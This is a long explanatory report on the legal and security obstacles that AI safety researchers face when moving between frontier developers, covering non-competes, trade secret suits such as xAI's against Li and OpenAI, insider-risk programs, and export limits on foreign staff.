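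The London researcher could try to shorten the wait or work elsewhere during it. The Irish Times reports that Greg Wilk, a technology executive, got an 18-month non-compete reduced to six months of garden leave because he was changing industry. A researcher moving between AI companies can't make that argument, but she could offer to stay off projects that compete with her old employer's. After month 6 she could work for a non-profit evaluator or a government testing body, since neither competes with the developer. During garden leave she would need the developer's permission, because she would still be its employee.

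### What giving notice can set off

An employer may cut off a researcher's access on the day she resigns, as OpenAI did to Dario Amodei's group in 2020. This protects the employer's secrets but can interrupt safety work. A researcher halfway through testing a model may get no chance to explain the results, so she should leave clear notes on the company's systems before she gives notice.

A developer may instead try to keep a researcher from leaving. According to Nolan, OpenAI reportedly offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million and additional equity worth $20 million or more to stop people from joining Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence.

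The employer may instead dismiss a departing researcher, sometimes before she has formally resigned. On 14 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it had rehired Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz from Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up run by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. Zoph and Metz had co-founded Thinking Machines, and Zoph was its chief technology officer.

The two companies gave different accounts of Zoph's exit. Murati wrote publicly that Thinking Machines had "parted ways" with him. She told staff that it had dismissed him for "unethical conduct", according to a report in Core Memory that Kahn and Goldman cite. Fidji Simo, the OpenAI executive who hired him, told her staff that Zoph had informed Murati on Monday that he was considering leaving, and that Murati fired him on Wednesday. Simo added that OpenAI did not share the concerns about his ethics.

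Both accounts could be true. The timing suggests that Zoph's plan to leave at least hastened his dismissal, but it doesn't show whether Thinking Machines had other grounds. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026) quotes Simo as saying the hires had been "in the works for several weeks", so the talks apparently began well before Zoph spoke to Murati. OpenAI had reason to defend its recruit, and Thinking Machines had reason to present losing a co-founder as its own decision. Neither company gave Kahn and Goldman an on-the-record explanation.

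Zoph's case shows how quickly someone can change employers in California, though he isn't a safety researcher. He lost one job and had another the same day. A researcher who mentioned leaving before she had a signed offer could lose her job without having another. A dismissed researcher can also face a public accusation that the next employer has to assess.

In England, an employer that wants an employee to leave immediately can usually pay her for the notice period instead of making her serve it, if the contract allows. If the employer seriously breaches the contract by dismissing her, it generally loses the right to enforce her non-compete.

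### Taking colleagues along

The day after OpenAI's announcement, news emerged that two more Thinking Machines researchers, Lia Guy and Ian O'Connell, were leaving, Guy for OpenAI. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the departures were mostly about money, and suggested that Simo may also have wanted to disrupt the start-up's fundraising.

Companies use non-solicitation clauses to stop departing employees from recruiting their former colleagues. Those colleagues can still apply to the new employer on their own, and its recruiters can usually approach them without the former employee's help.

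English courts can enforce a clause that stops a departing researcher from recruiting former colleagues, if the clause is reasonable. Eversheds Sutherland's *The UK Government Signals Reform Of Non-compete Clauses* (2026) lists workforce stability among the interests an employer may protect. A six-month clause covering senior people the researcher worked with is therefore much more likely to be enforced than a two-year clause covering every employee. The British government may also restrict these clauses, since its 2025 working paper asked about them. Australia plans to ban them, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *PM Announces Plans To Restrict The Use Of Non-competes* (2026).

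Non-solicitation clauses are probably void in California, though the law is less settled than it is for non-competes. A state appeals court struck one down in 2018 in a case about recruiters, and some federal judges have applied its reasoning to other jobs. An older decision had upheld such a clause, and the state's Supreme Court hasn't resolved the conflict. The non-solicitation terms that OpenAI promised in 2024 not to enforce might therefore have failed in court anyway.

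In both places, employees owe their employer loyalty until they leave. A team leader who recruits her staff for a rival while still in the job risks a lawsuit, even in California. Resigning first and talking to colleagues afterwards is safer, if her contract and local law allow it.

Murati's company shows how freely groups can form in California. Nolan reports that she had hired about 20 people from OpenAI before she announced Thinking Machines in February 2025. People follow colleagues out of DeepMind too. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked with Jumper on the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic shortly after he did, according to Nolan. It isn't known whether he encouraged them.

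Waiting periods can split up a group of researchers who resign together, even when nobody has broken a non-solicitation clause. Five safety researchers who resigned together in San Francisco could start at a rival in the same week. In London, with restrictions of three to twelve months, the first might start nine months before the last.

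## What a researcher may take to a rival under trade secret law

A safety researcher who is free to join a rival immediately must still protect her old employer's trade secrets. The law lets her use her general skill and experience in the new job, but not disclose what the old employer discovered and kept secret. Much of what a safety researcher knows is hard to classify as one or the other.

### The test for a trade secret

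The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects business, scientific and technical information that meets two conditions. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against a former engineer quotes both:

- The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret.
- The information is valuable because others who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.

California's trade secrets act has nearly the same test, but in California a defendant who argues that the information was easy to find generally has to prove it.

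The *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued in a suit between xAI and OpenAI, lists three unlawful acts: acquiring a secret that one knows or should know was obtained by improper means, disclosing a secret without the owner's consent, and using a secret without that consent. Knowing a secret isn't unlawful by itself. Improper means include theft and breach of a duty of secrecy, but not independent discovery. A researcher who copies a folder of secret test results to her own laptop on her last day may therefore break the law even if she never opens the folder.

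A researcher can take her general skills to a rival, even if she learned them on secret projects. These include designing experiments, noticing when a model is gaming a test and judging which research is worth doing. She can also use general lessons, such as that a safety test should include cases in which the model appears to be unmonitored. But the 40 specific cases that exposed unsafe behaviour in her old employer's unreleased model are probably a trade secret, even if she memorised them instead of copying the file. Her old employer would find it much harder to prove that she had used them if she had only memorised them.

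Companies tend to claim more than the law protects. xAI wrote in its complaint that trade secrets cover "nearly all" of its developments, including know-how. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, points out that not all confidential information about a frontier model qualifies, and that courts increasingly expect a company that sues to identify the secret precisely. But xAI's employment contract also covers any non-public information that a competitor could use to xAI's disadvantage. Under a contract like that, a finding can be confidential even if it isn't a trade secret.

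### Inevitable disclosure

In some states, a company can ask a court to keep a former employee out of a job at a rival because the new work would necessarily draw on the company's secrets. Lawyers call this theory inevitable disclosure. In the best-known case, from 1995, a federal appeals court upheld an order that kept a PepsiCo manager out of his new job at Quaker for about five months. PepsiCo didn't have to show that he had already used its secrets.

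California rejects the theory of inevitable disclosure. Beck Reed Riden explains that in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a state appeals court reasoned that the theory would turn an ordinary employment agreement into a non-compete, which California doesn't allow. In *Silvaco v. Intel* (2010), another state appeals court held that possessing a trade secret without using it isn't misappropriation. Judges also can't use the federal act simply to stop someone from taking a job, and any conditions they set must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation, not merely on what the person knows.

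California's rejection of inevitable disclosure helps safety researchers more than most employees, because nearly everything they know is relevant to a rival's safety work. If the state accepted the doctrine, a court could bar someone who had tested one developer's models for dangerous capabilities from doing the same work at another. Researchers in other states can't count on the same protection.

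### What this means for safety knowledge

No well-known ruling applies these tests to safety research, so the table gives reasonable guesses. A researcher's contract may be stricter.

| What she knows | Can she use it at a rival? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Published alignment methods | Yes | Anyone can read them |
| How to design and run a good safety test | Yes | General skill |
| Failures that outsiders can find in a released model | Usually, if the rival finds them by its own testing | Easy to discover, but her inside explanation of the cause may be secret |
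| Unpublished negative results | Doubtful | Knowing what fails can save a rival time and money |
| The idea behind an unpublished test | Doubtful | It may be an obvious next step or a valuable invention |
| Unreleased test questions and answers | No | The company paid to develop them and keeps them secret |
| Training data, settings and methods | No | They are central to a developer's competitive position |
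| Failures of an unreleased model | No | They reveal the company's plans and weaknesses |
| Unfixed ways around a model's safeguards | No | They are confidential, and disclosure could help someone misuse the model |

Negative results are probably the most awkward case for safety. The official commentary on the model law that California adapted says proof that a process won't work can be a trade secret, because it can be very valuable to a competitor. Suppose a researcher spent eight months on a training method meant to stop a model from lying, and found it only taught the model to lie in ways the tests missed. If her new colleagues propose the same method, warning them might disclose her former employer's trade secret.

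If she tells her new team about her result, she may disclose a trade secret, and if she argues against the project without explaining why, she may still be using one. If she says nothing, the team could waste eight months, or release a model that they wrongly believe is honest. She can point to any published research that raises the same worry. If there is none, she should speak to the new employer's lawyers before she speaks to her team. She should tell the lawyers only what kind of problem it is, since the details are the secret.

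A developer has a safety reason as well as a commercial one to keep its test questions secret, because a model trained on them can pass without being safe. The rival can still write its own questions on the same subject. This takes longer, but it may catch failures that the old set missed.

The simplest way to take a finding to a new employer is to publish it first, with the old employer's permission, because anyone can use a published finding. A researcher who plans to leave might reasonably finish her papers before giving notice, though the company can keep her findings secret long after she leaves by delaying publication.

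### xAI's suit against Xuechen Li

Xuechen Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers, and helped develop and train Grok, its main model. According to xAI, he copied confidential files from his work laptop to his own storage on 25 July 2025, the day he received the last of about $7 million from selling xAI shares. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI. On 1 August he signed a certificate stating that he had returned everything.

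xAI noticed the copying on 11 August, during a routine review of its security logs. It says that Li, with his lawyer present, admitted in a handwritten statement that he had taken the files and tried to hide it. Li agreed to let xAI's experts search his devices and accounts, but xAI says he left out the password for the most important account. The company sued on 28 August.

Judge Lin issued a temporary restraining order five days later. Li's lawyer had conceded that she would issue one, but worried that parts of the order could make Li incriminate himself in a possible criminal case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) gave Li three business days to surrender his devices and accounts for examination.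 He could have no role in generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed that all its confidential information in his possession had been deleted. He also couldn't discuss generative AI with their staff.

The order was due to expire on 7 October unless the court extended it. The temporary order didn't settle whether Li stole trade secrets, but it led OpenAI to withdraw its job offer. The restriction would be just as severe for a safety researcher at a frontier developer, because almost all of her work involves generative AI.

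### xAI's suit against OpenAI

In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired eight xAI employees as part of a scheme to get xAI's secrets. xAI said that an OpenAI recruiter had exchanged encrypted messages with Li while he was copying files. It also said that another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, had sent xAI source code to his own device a day after accepting OpenAI's offer.

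Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026) quotes her comment that "notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself". Her notice before the hearing had explained the problem for each employee. Li had never worked at OpenAI, partly because xAI had won its order against him. Fraiture had worked there, but xAI offered no facts suggesting he used the code after he arrived. Lin wrote that if taking the code were enough, a company could face liability whenever a recruit had secretly taken something when leaving a previous job.

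Judge Lin gave xAI three weeks to amend its complaint and refused its request for a six-month pause to investigate, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the new complaint focused on a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. On 15 June Lin dismissed the suit again, this time without permission to amend. She reasoned that a ruling for xAI could expose employers to liability "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

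This is somewhat reassuring for safety researchers, who have to describe their work to get hired. But the ruling protects the company that hires them far more than it protects anyone who copies files. xAI failed twice against OpenAI, but in less than a week it got an order that kept Li from working.

Even a better complaint might have failed later, because a company would struggle to prove that a stolen file had influenced a model. Beck Reed Riden notes that even the people who build these models don't fully understand how they work. Courts have sometimes treated the speed of a rival's progress as evidence instead. In a 2019 case about self-driving cars, a judge was persuaded partly by an expert who said that a rival could not have independently developed the abilities it demonstrated ten weeks after an employee left the plaintiff. A safety researcher who rebuilds a year's worth of tests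 in a few weeks could invite the same suspicion, even if she was quick only because she was experienced.

### Apple's suit against OpenAI

Apple sued OpenAI on 10 July 2026 over hardware trade secrets. The defendants include Chang Liu, an electrical engineer who left Apple for OpenAI that January, and Tang Yew Tan, a 24-year Apple veteran who is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer, according to PPC Land. Apple alleges that Liu downloaded dozens of confidential files while already working on hardware for OpenAI. Ars Technica's *Apple sues OpenAI after ex-engineer allegedly used bug to steal trade secrets* (2026) reports that a bug let him keep access to Apple's servers for weeks after he left the company.

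Unlike xAI, Apple also makes claims about what OpenAI itself did. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler lists allegations that OpenAI told Apple employees to bring design files and prototypes to interviews, and gave recruits an internal Apple document about Apple's security checks on departing employees. According to Claims Journal's *Apple Suing OpenAI, Two Former Employees for Trade Secrets Theft* (2026), Apple alleges that OpenAI advised recruits to hide where they were going so that Apple wouldn't cut off their access during their notice period.

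If Apple can prove this, its case against OpenAI will be much stronger than xAI's was. Employers routinely ask candidates to describe past work, but they don't routinely ask for unreleased prototypes. In Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026), Stanford law professor Mark Lemley similarly said that OpenAI was free under California law to hire hundreds of Apple employees, but would have a problem if they took confidential documents and OpenAI was using them.

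Apple has asked for preliminary and permanent injunctions in its trade secret suit against OpenAI. JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026) reports that Apple counts its testing methods among its trade secrets. An AI developer could make the same claim about its safety tests. The case may take years to resolve. Apple's 2022 suit against the chip start-up Rivos, also over departing staff, took about two years to settle.

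### Why safety researchers have not been the targets

Neither xAI nor Apple sued a safety researcher. Li trained models, and Liu and Tan worked on hardware. There is no well-known trade secret suit by a frontier developer against a safety researcher, although a company can settle such a dispute privately with a letter.

There are too few safety researchers for this to be strong evidence that they won't be sued. They may also be less likely to copy valuable code, and a developer that sued one would risk looking as if it wanted to suppress a warning. A developer can also act without suing, as OpenAI did when it dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 over sensitive information. But a safety researcher who took training code would have no special defence.

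### How the hiring company protects itself

Before the interview, a careful company tells candidates in writing not to bring documents or describe confidential work. Its interviewers ask about published research or set new problems. The offer letter repeats the warning, and the recruit confirms that she has kept nothing from her old job.

The new employer then gives her a new laptop and new accounts, and forbids her to connect old drives or personal cloud storage. If she finds old work files at home, she should ask a lawyer how to return them before she deletes anything, because deleting them first may look like destroying evidence. xAI's exit certificate, for example, requires leavers to give the company a copy of any confidential information on their personal systems and then delete it.

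Written warnings help show that the company didn't encourage theft. But as Lin's notice explains, an employer can still be liable if a recruit uses stolen secrets within the scope of her job and at least partly for the employer's benefit, even if it told her not to. A cautious company therefore also keeps new recruits away from projects that overlap with their old ones, usually for a set period, and records how it developed its own methods.

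This last precaution can defeat the purpose of hiring a safety researcher. Suppose a developer recruits someone because she ran a rival's tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. The developer's lawyers worry that she remembers the rival's unreleased questions and results, so they keep her off biological testing for six months. She starts on time and on full pay, but spends those months reviewing published papers and testing for unrelated risks. Meanwhile, the developer may release a new model without the advice it hired her to give.

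An engineer who builds data pipelines might be just as useful on another project, but a safety specialist often can't switch projects so easily because her expertise concerns one danger. Companies rarely publish their rules for assigning recruits, so it is unclear how often this happens. The closest public example is the court's restrictions on Li, which followed an accusation of theft.

California law probably doesn't require a company to bar a new researcher from her whole subject, at least if she copied nothing and the company didn't ask her for secrets. A narrower rule would let her write new biological tests from published sources but keep her away from decisions about how to train the model. A colleague who never worked for her old employer could choose the questions, and the team could keep dated notes showing where the questions came from. She could also ask her old employer to agree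 in writing to a list of topics she may work on. It has little reason to help a rival, but it might agree if it wants similar agreements for its own recruits.

She should settle these limits before she accepts the offer, while she can still turn it down.

### Should safety findings be exempt?

The case for an exemption is that a developer can benefit when a rival uses its safety findings. If one company knows that a popular safety test misses dangerous behaviour, everyone, including that company's own staff, is safer when the other companies know it too. A rival that stops using the test mostly reduces a shared danger, unlike one that takes business from xAI by learning how to make Grok cheaper to train.

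The law makes some exceptions for the public's benefit. The federal act protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law, and California's SB 53 protects certain reports of catastrophic danger. Neither exception covers a researcher who tells a rival's safety team that a method doesn't work.

Critics of a broad exemption can reply that safety knowledge and knowledge of how to build better models are often the same. OpenAI's research on learning from human preferences was meant to make models follow people's intentions, and it also helped make ChatGPT a successful product. A full explanation of why a model learned to lie may include what data the company used, how it rewarded the model and how large the model was, all of which a rival could use to build a stronger model.

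An exemption would also need someone to decide what counts as safety. If departing researchers decided for themselves, an engineer could argue that almost any training method counts. Going by job title wouldn't solve this, because someone who switches from pre-training to safety research, as Jacob Coxon reportedly did, still remembers the pre-training work. Developers might also respond to an exemption by sharing less with their safety staff.

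Governments could instead require developers to publish some findings. xAI has challenged a California law that requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data, arguing among other things that the state is taking its trade secrets without compensation, as PPC Land reports. In March 2026 a federal court refused to suspend the law while the case continues, because xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The ruling is mildly encouraging for disclosure laws, but a developer could object more strongly to publishing detailed safety results than to publishing a summary.

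Sharing safety findings between companies looks more practical than a trade secret exemption for individual researchers. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests they had run on each other's released models. Developers could go further and agree on a list of findings that safety staff may take to a new employer, such as safety methods that failed and kinds of dangerous behaviour that standard tests miss. The list would exclude details of how models were trained. The researcher who spent eight months on the failed method could then warn her new colleagues about it.

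That warning would be enough to stop them from relying on the method, but it might not be enough to help them fix it. They might need to reproduce the failure first, which could require training details she still couldn't share. The critics are right that the two kinds of knowledge can't be fully separated, but a developer can often share a warning without the training details behind it.

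## Security vetting and insider-risk programs when hiring from a rival

A developer that hires from a rival has to decide how soon to show the new hire its secrets. Although most recruits are who they say they are and want the job for ordinary reasons, Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that Anthropic, before its stock-market listing, warned investors that people had sought jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to try. The company also warned that competitors and state-backed groups could put pressure on staff after they joined.

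Companies use insider-risk programs to detect when their own people misuse their access. These programs can delay or restrict a safety researcher whom nobody seriously suspects of wrongdoing.

### What an insider-risk program does

Before hiring someone, an employer usually confirms the candidate's identity and past jobs and looks for a criminal record. 虎嗅网's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a Chinese article on security hiring at AI companies, reports that the security chief of Verkada, a security camera company, recommends much more for companies whose work affects national security. He would check finances, social ties and social media, add a lie-detector test where necessary, and repeat the financial checks after the person joins. His advice may go well beyond what frontier developers do. Anthropic has told the Financial Times that its vetting is strict.

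Once the researcher starts, she should have access only to the systems and parts of the building that her job requires. Constantin reports that OpenAI separates parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and that Meta keeps other staff out of the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab, where even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

RAND, an American research organization, recommended in its 2024 report on securing model weights that developers reduce the number of people with access to them. The report defines five security levels by how capable an attacker each could stop. Level three is the first meant to stop insiders, along with criminal gangs, and levels four and five are meant to withstand operations by capable states.

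Companies also record what staff do on their systems. 虎嗅网 describes three common kinds of software: one gathers security logs from across the company, another checks whether sensitive data is leaving it, and a third raises an alert when someone's behaviour suddenly changes.

Investigators then work out whether an alert reflects a real problem. In 2024 OpenAI advertised for someone to combine data from different sources and run discreet investigations with its legal and human resources staff, according to MSPoweruser's *OpenAI now hires investigators to crack down on leakers from inside*. The duties in Anthropic's advertisement for a similar job include "sensitive interviews" with employees and checking whether outsiders are targeting them, according to 虎嗅网. An investigator may therefore contact a researcher because an outsider has been asking about her.

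When an employee resigns, the company ends her access, collects her devices and may review what she copied. That review also matters to the new employer, because stolen files can end up on its machines. In a criminal case against former Google engineers, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that Google's trade secrets reached work devices at two other companies.

### How quickly developers are hiring investigators

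According to Revelio Labs, which tracks hiring, Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI's count rose from nine in 2025 to 22 in 2026. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports these figures, which run to mid-November.

Much of the increase at Anthropic reflects the company's overall growth. Its nine hires in 2024 were about 1% of its 940 employees at the end of that year. If everyone hired since then has stayed, the total of 56 is also about 1% of the 5,300 people it employed in September 2026. Revelio's category probably includes people who track foreign hackers as well as those who investigate staff, so the insider-risk team may be smaller.

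The jobs have become more senior. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI's 2024 advertisement called for three years' experience and offered $140,000 to $275,000. A current one, for a senior global security investigator, calls for eight years' experience and a US security clearance, with a base salary of $230,400 to $500,000.

OpenAI and Anthropic both recruit from the intelligence agencies. Constantin reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, in charge of corporate security. Anthropic has hired former intelligence staff for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own employees. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent quoted in The Straits Times' *Help wanted*, said that demand for such staff "outstrips the supply of people with relevant experience". This shortage could delay recruits if their checks have to wait for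 a qualified investigator.

In 2025 OpenAI dismissed some members of its insider-risk team, according to Zafar's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*. OpenAI said that it faced a wider range of threats as it grew and had to change the team in response. The hires that Revelio counted later are consistent with that explanation, but they could also mean that the company dismissed too many people and had to rebuild the team.

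### The arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan

On 9 October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI. On 30 September staff had found an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port. Prosecutors say that cameras filmed Alfozan, who had no permission to enter the room, checking behind the television on 5 October, and that security staff found a similar device in his bag later that day, according to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*.

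The indictment charges Alfozan with intercepting oral communications, which carries a sentence of up to five years in prison. It doesn't charge him with espionage or stealing trade secrets, as Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* explains. The article's headline treats the allegations as proven, but Alfozan has pleaded not guilty.

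Prosecutors say they found 540 recordings, including dozens of meetings at OpenAI, on a device belonging to a Saudi engineer suspected of bugging the company's headquarters. They say they also found trade-secret material on his computer. They allege that he was often in touch with people connected to the Saudi government, including a member of the royal family who tried to recruit him for a new AI venture, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. But in November prosecutors told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.

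Judge Alex Tse had kept Alfozan in jail as a flight risk. Alfozan had bought a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October, though his lawyers pointed out that he had an interview for American citizenship in November. On 24 November Tse ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond and said there was "no spy story that we are talking about right now". Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* gives 20 January as the trial date, which the defence wants to postpone.

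One of Alfozan's lawyers called the allegations "wholly out of character", Mint reports. Another, David Rizk, predicted that most or all of the government's concerns would "prove illusory". In a court filing, the defence denied that he had any special or covert ties to the Saudi government.

Screening would probably not have kept Alfozan out. His profile listed degrees or studies at MIT and Berkeley, he had worked at Meta, and he had been at OpenAI for more than a year, according to The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?*. Prosecutors say he used an AI tool for about a month to look up buildings, meeting rooms and executives' locations. If that is true, tighter limits on what the tool would show an ordinary engineer might have helped more than longer pre-hire screening.

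His motive is also unknown. Prosecutors suggested in a filing that he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both (quoted in Khaleej Times, *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case*, 2026). A company that responds by distrusting Saudi recruits may be screening for the wrong thing. OpenAI has seen no sign that he accessed customer data, source code or model weights without permission, according to The Free Press Journal.

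### Years of warnings about wide access

Reuters found that several former OpenAI employees were not surprised by the recorder. Five people familiar with the matter said that staff had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT launched in 2022. Some staff concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic.

Their main complaint was that too many people had access to too much information. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared repository, so anyone with access to it could read technical details of projects unrelated to their own work. The repository was large and confusing, which may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it quickly. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at the company, expressed the worry in the title of an internal memo, "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab".

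OpenAI disputes part of this account. It says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict controls, that the shared store doesn't contain model weights, and that it invests heavily in protection against insiders. One of Reuters' sources said that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August 2026.

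With wide access, a safety researcher can read how a model was trained without asking the people who trained it, and notice a problem that nobody thought to show her. Someone who joined OpenAI in 2022 could probably learn how the company works much faster than someone who joins after the recent changes. The five people who spoke to Reuters were worried about theft, but the reforms they wanted would also make it harder for safety staff to look into other teams' work uninvited.

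Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, argued that competition makes AI leaders unwilling to give up speed for security. That suggests companies will resist any check that delays a valuable engineer. They may be more willing to delay a safety researcher, whose absence is less likely to hold up a product.

### The government letter that cut off Anthropic's foreign staff

The government sets some of these limits. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States can count as an export. "Foreign person" includes people on work visas but not permanent residents.

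Anthropic had no way to screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide. It also barred its own foreign employees from using them, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation.

A safety researcher on a work visa could therefore have lost access to Anthropic's newest models for up to 18 days, however long she had worked there. That is a short interruption in an ordinary year, but it would matter much more during a fast takeoff, or if she was testing a model that the company was about to release.

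The agreement applied only to those two models, so the government could send another company a similar letter. Homeland Security Newswire, citing The Information, reports that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from frontier models altogether, until the industry objected. A researcher on a visa can't avoid this risk by choosing carefully between developers, because it comes from the government and could affect any American company.

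A presidential memorandum known as NSPM-11, issued a week before the letter, was more helpful. It directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to partner with willing AI companies to secure their most advanced models, and listed "assisting with personnel vetting" as one way to help. Government agencies can check some things that a private employer can't, such as whether a candidate's contacts appear in intelligence files. The FBI already gives companies counterintelligence assessments and advice on infiltration, according to ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*.

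The memorandum doesn't settle how quickly the agencies would answer, or what a company should do with a warning it isn't allowed to explain to the candidate. An employer that asked for help might also find it hard to hire someone after an agency had expressed doubts, even on weak grounds.

### What changes for someone hired from a rival

The loss of access in June is the clearest documented effect on any group of employees. Companies have also confirmed that they vet, restrict and monitor staff. Any estimate of how much these measures slow a safety researcher who changes employers rests mostly on inference.

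| Measure | Likely effect on a recruit from a rival | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Background check | A later start, unless the check runs during her notice period | Anthropic confirms that it vets staff; the delay is inferred |
| Nationality limits | No access to some models | Documented at Anthropic in June 2026 |
| Access by need | Less sight of other teams' work | Companies describe the controls; the effect on safety work is inferred |
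| Monitoring | More alerts in the first months | Anthropic confirms monitoring; the effect on recruits is inferred |
| Investigation | Lost time, damaged reputation or dismissal | Documented for established staff, including the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 |

Monitoring may cause trouble for a new hire even if she does nothing wrong. Software that flags unusual behaviour compares it with a normal pattern, and she has none yet. In her first month she will probably open hundreds of unfamiliar documents across several projects to learn how the company works, and someone collecting secrets for a rival might do the same. A sensible investigator will take her start date into account but may still want to talk to her.

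Suspicion of divided loyalty is harder to document. Mint reports, from the Wall Street Journal, that frequent moves between companies are one way information leaks, and the lawsuits over copied files give employers a reason to worry. A third developer might see a researcher who left one developer after three years and another after six months as a risk, but she might have left because she was unhappy or to follow the work she thought most important.

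Safety researchers also tend to have friends at several developers and at outside evaluators. They share methods, read one another's drafts and sometimes try to agree on common standards. These contacts make them better at their jobs, but an investigator who sees regular messages to people at two competitors could easily misread the messages. Before starting, researchers can reduce this risk by telling their new employer about close friends and partners at rivals and asking which subjects they may discuss with them.

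The reporting by Reuters and the Wall Street Journal covers thefts, break-ins and warnings to staff, but no case of a developer refusing to hire a safety researcher after a security check. Such cases would be hard to find, because employers rarely tell rejected candidates that security was the reason, and candidates have little to gain by making it public.

### Who is likely to wait longest

Foreign nationals face the greatest uncertainty. Mint reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all employ many of them, and that China supplies much of the world's leading AI talent. Several Trump administration officials have described Chinese employees at these companies as a national security weakness. Checks on people who have lived in several countries also take more work, because investigators have to confirm records abroad, sometimes with governments that won't cooperate.

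The kind of safety research matters too. A theorist can do much of her work with published papers and released models, but someone who tests for dangerous capabilities needs unreleased models, sometimes with their safeguards switched off. The test results may also be dangerous. Homeland Security Newswire notes that testing whether a model can help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons could release controlled information to the tester. A foreign tester might then need a licence to see her own results, even if the government placed no controls on the model.

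A Chinese citizen who tests models for biological risks would therefore probably wait longest for full access, though she may have exactly the experience the company lacks. An American who studies how to make models honest and has worked at one previous developer might have full access within weeks.

Until recently, some start-ups hardly thought about spies. John Carlin, a former Justice Department official, described meeting such companies in Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024). A researcher who joined one of them early may never have been seriously vetted, which would leave a new employer with no earlier check to rely on.

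### How strict should vetting be?

The safety case for strict vetting is strong. Whoever steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards or monitoring, and the developer can't take it back. The theft would quickly undo most of the benefit of years spent making the model refuse dangerous requests. Stolen AI research is also quick to use. Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, told Axios that someone who steals chip designs still needs to build the hardware, whereas AI is code that others can soon put to new uses.

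In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing thousands of pages of confidential AI information for China. According to the indictment, he began in 2021, shortly after a Chinese start-up offered to make him chief technology officer.

But Ding was already a Google employee when he received that offer. Aviv Nahum, who runs a company that sells insider-risk software, told the Wall Street Journal that companies traditionally verify someone's identity and then trust them, which misses threats that develop later. Nahum has a commercial interest in this argument, but the Ding case fits it, and so does the Alfozan case if the charges are true. In both, the alleged wrongdoing began after the person was hired. Longer checks before the start date would delay every recruit and might not have caught either man.

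Another weakness of long checks is that nearly everyone they flag is innocent, because few applicants intend to steal secrets. Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs at frontier developers and two of them are thieves. A check that catches half of the thieves and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else will flag one thief and about 50 honest people, and miss the other thief. These numbers are invented, but the result would be similar for any rare threat.

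A company that rejected all 51 candidates would lose 50 good recruits to stop one thief. Rejecting them all might be justified for a job with direct access to model weights, because one theft could do enormous harm. For most safety jobs, it would be better to hire them with narrower access and review them again after a few months.

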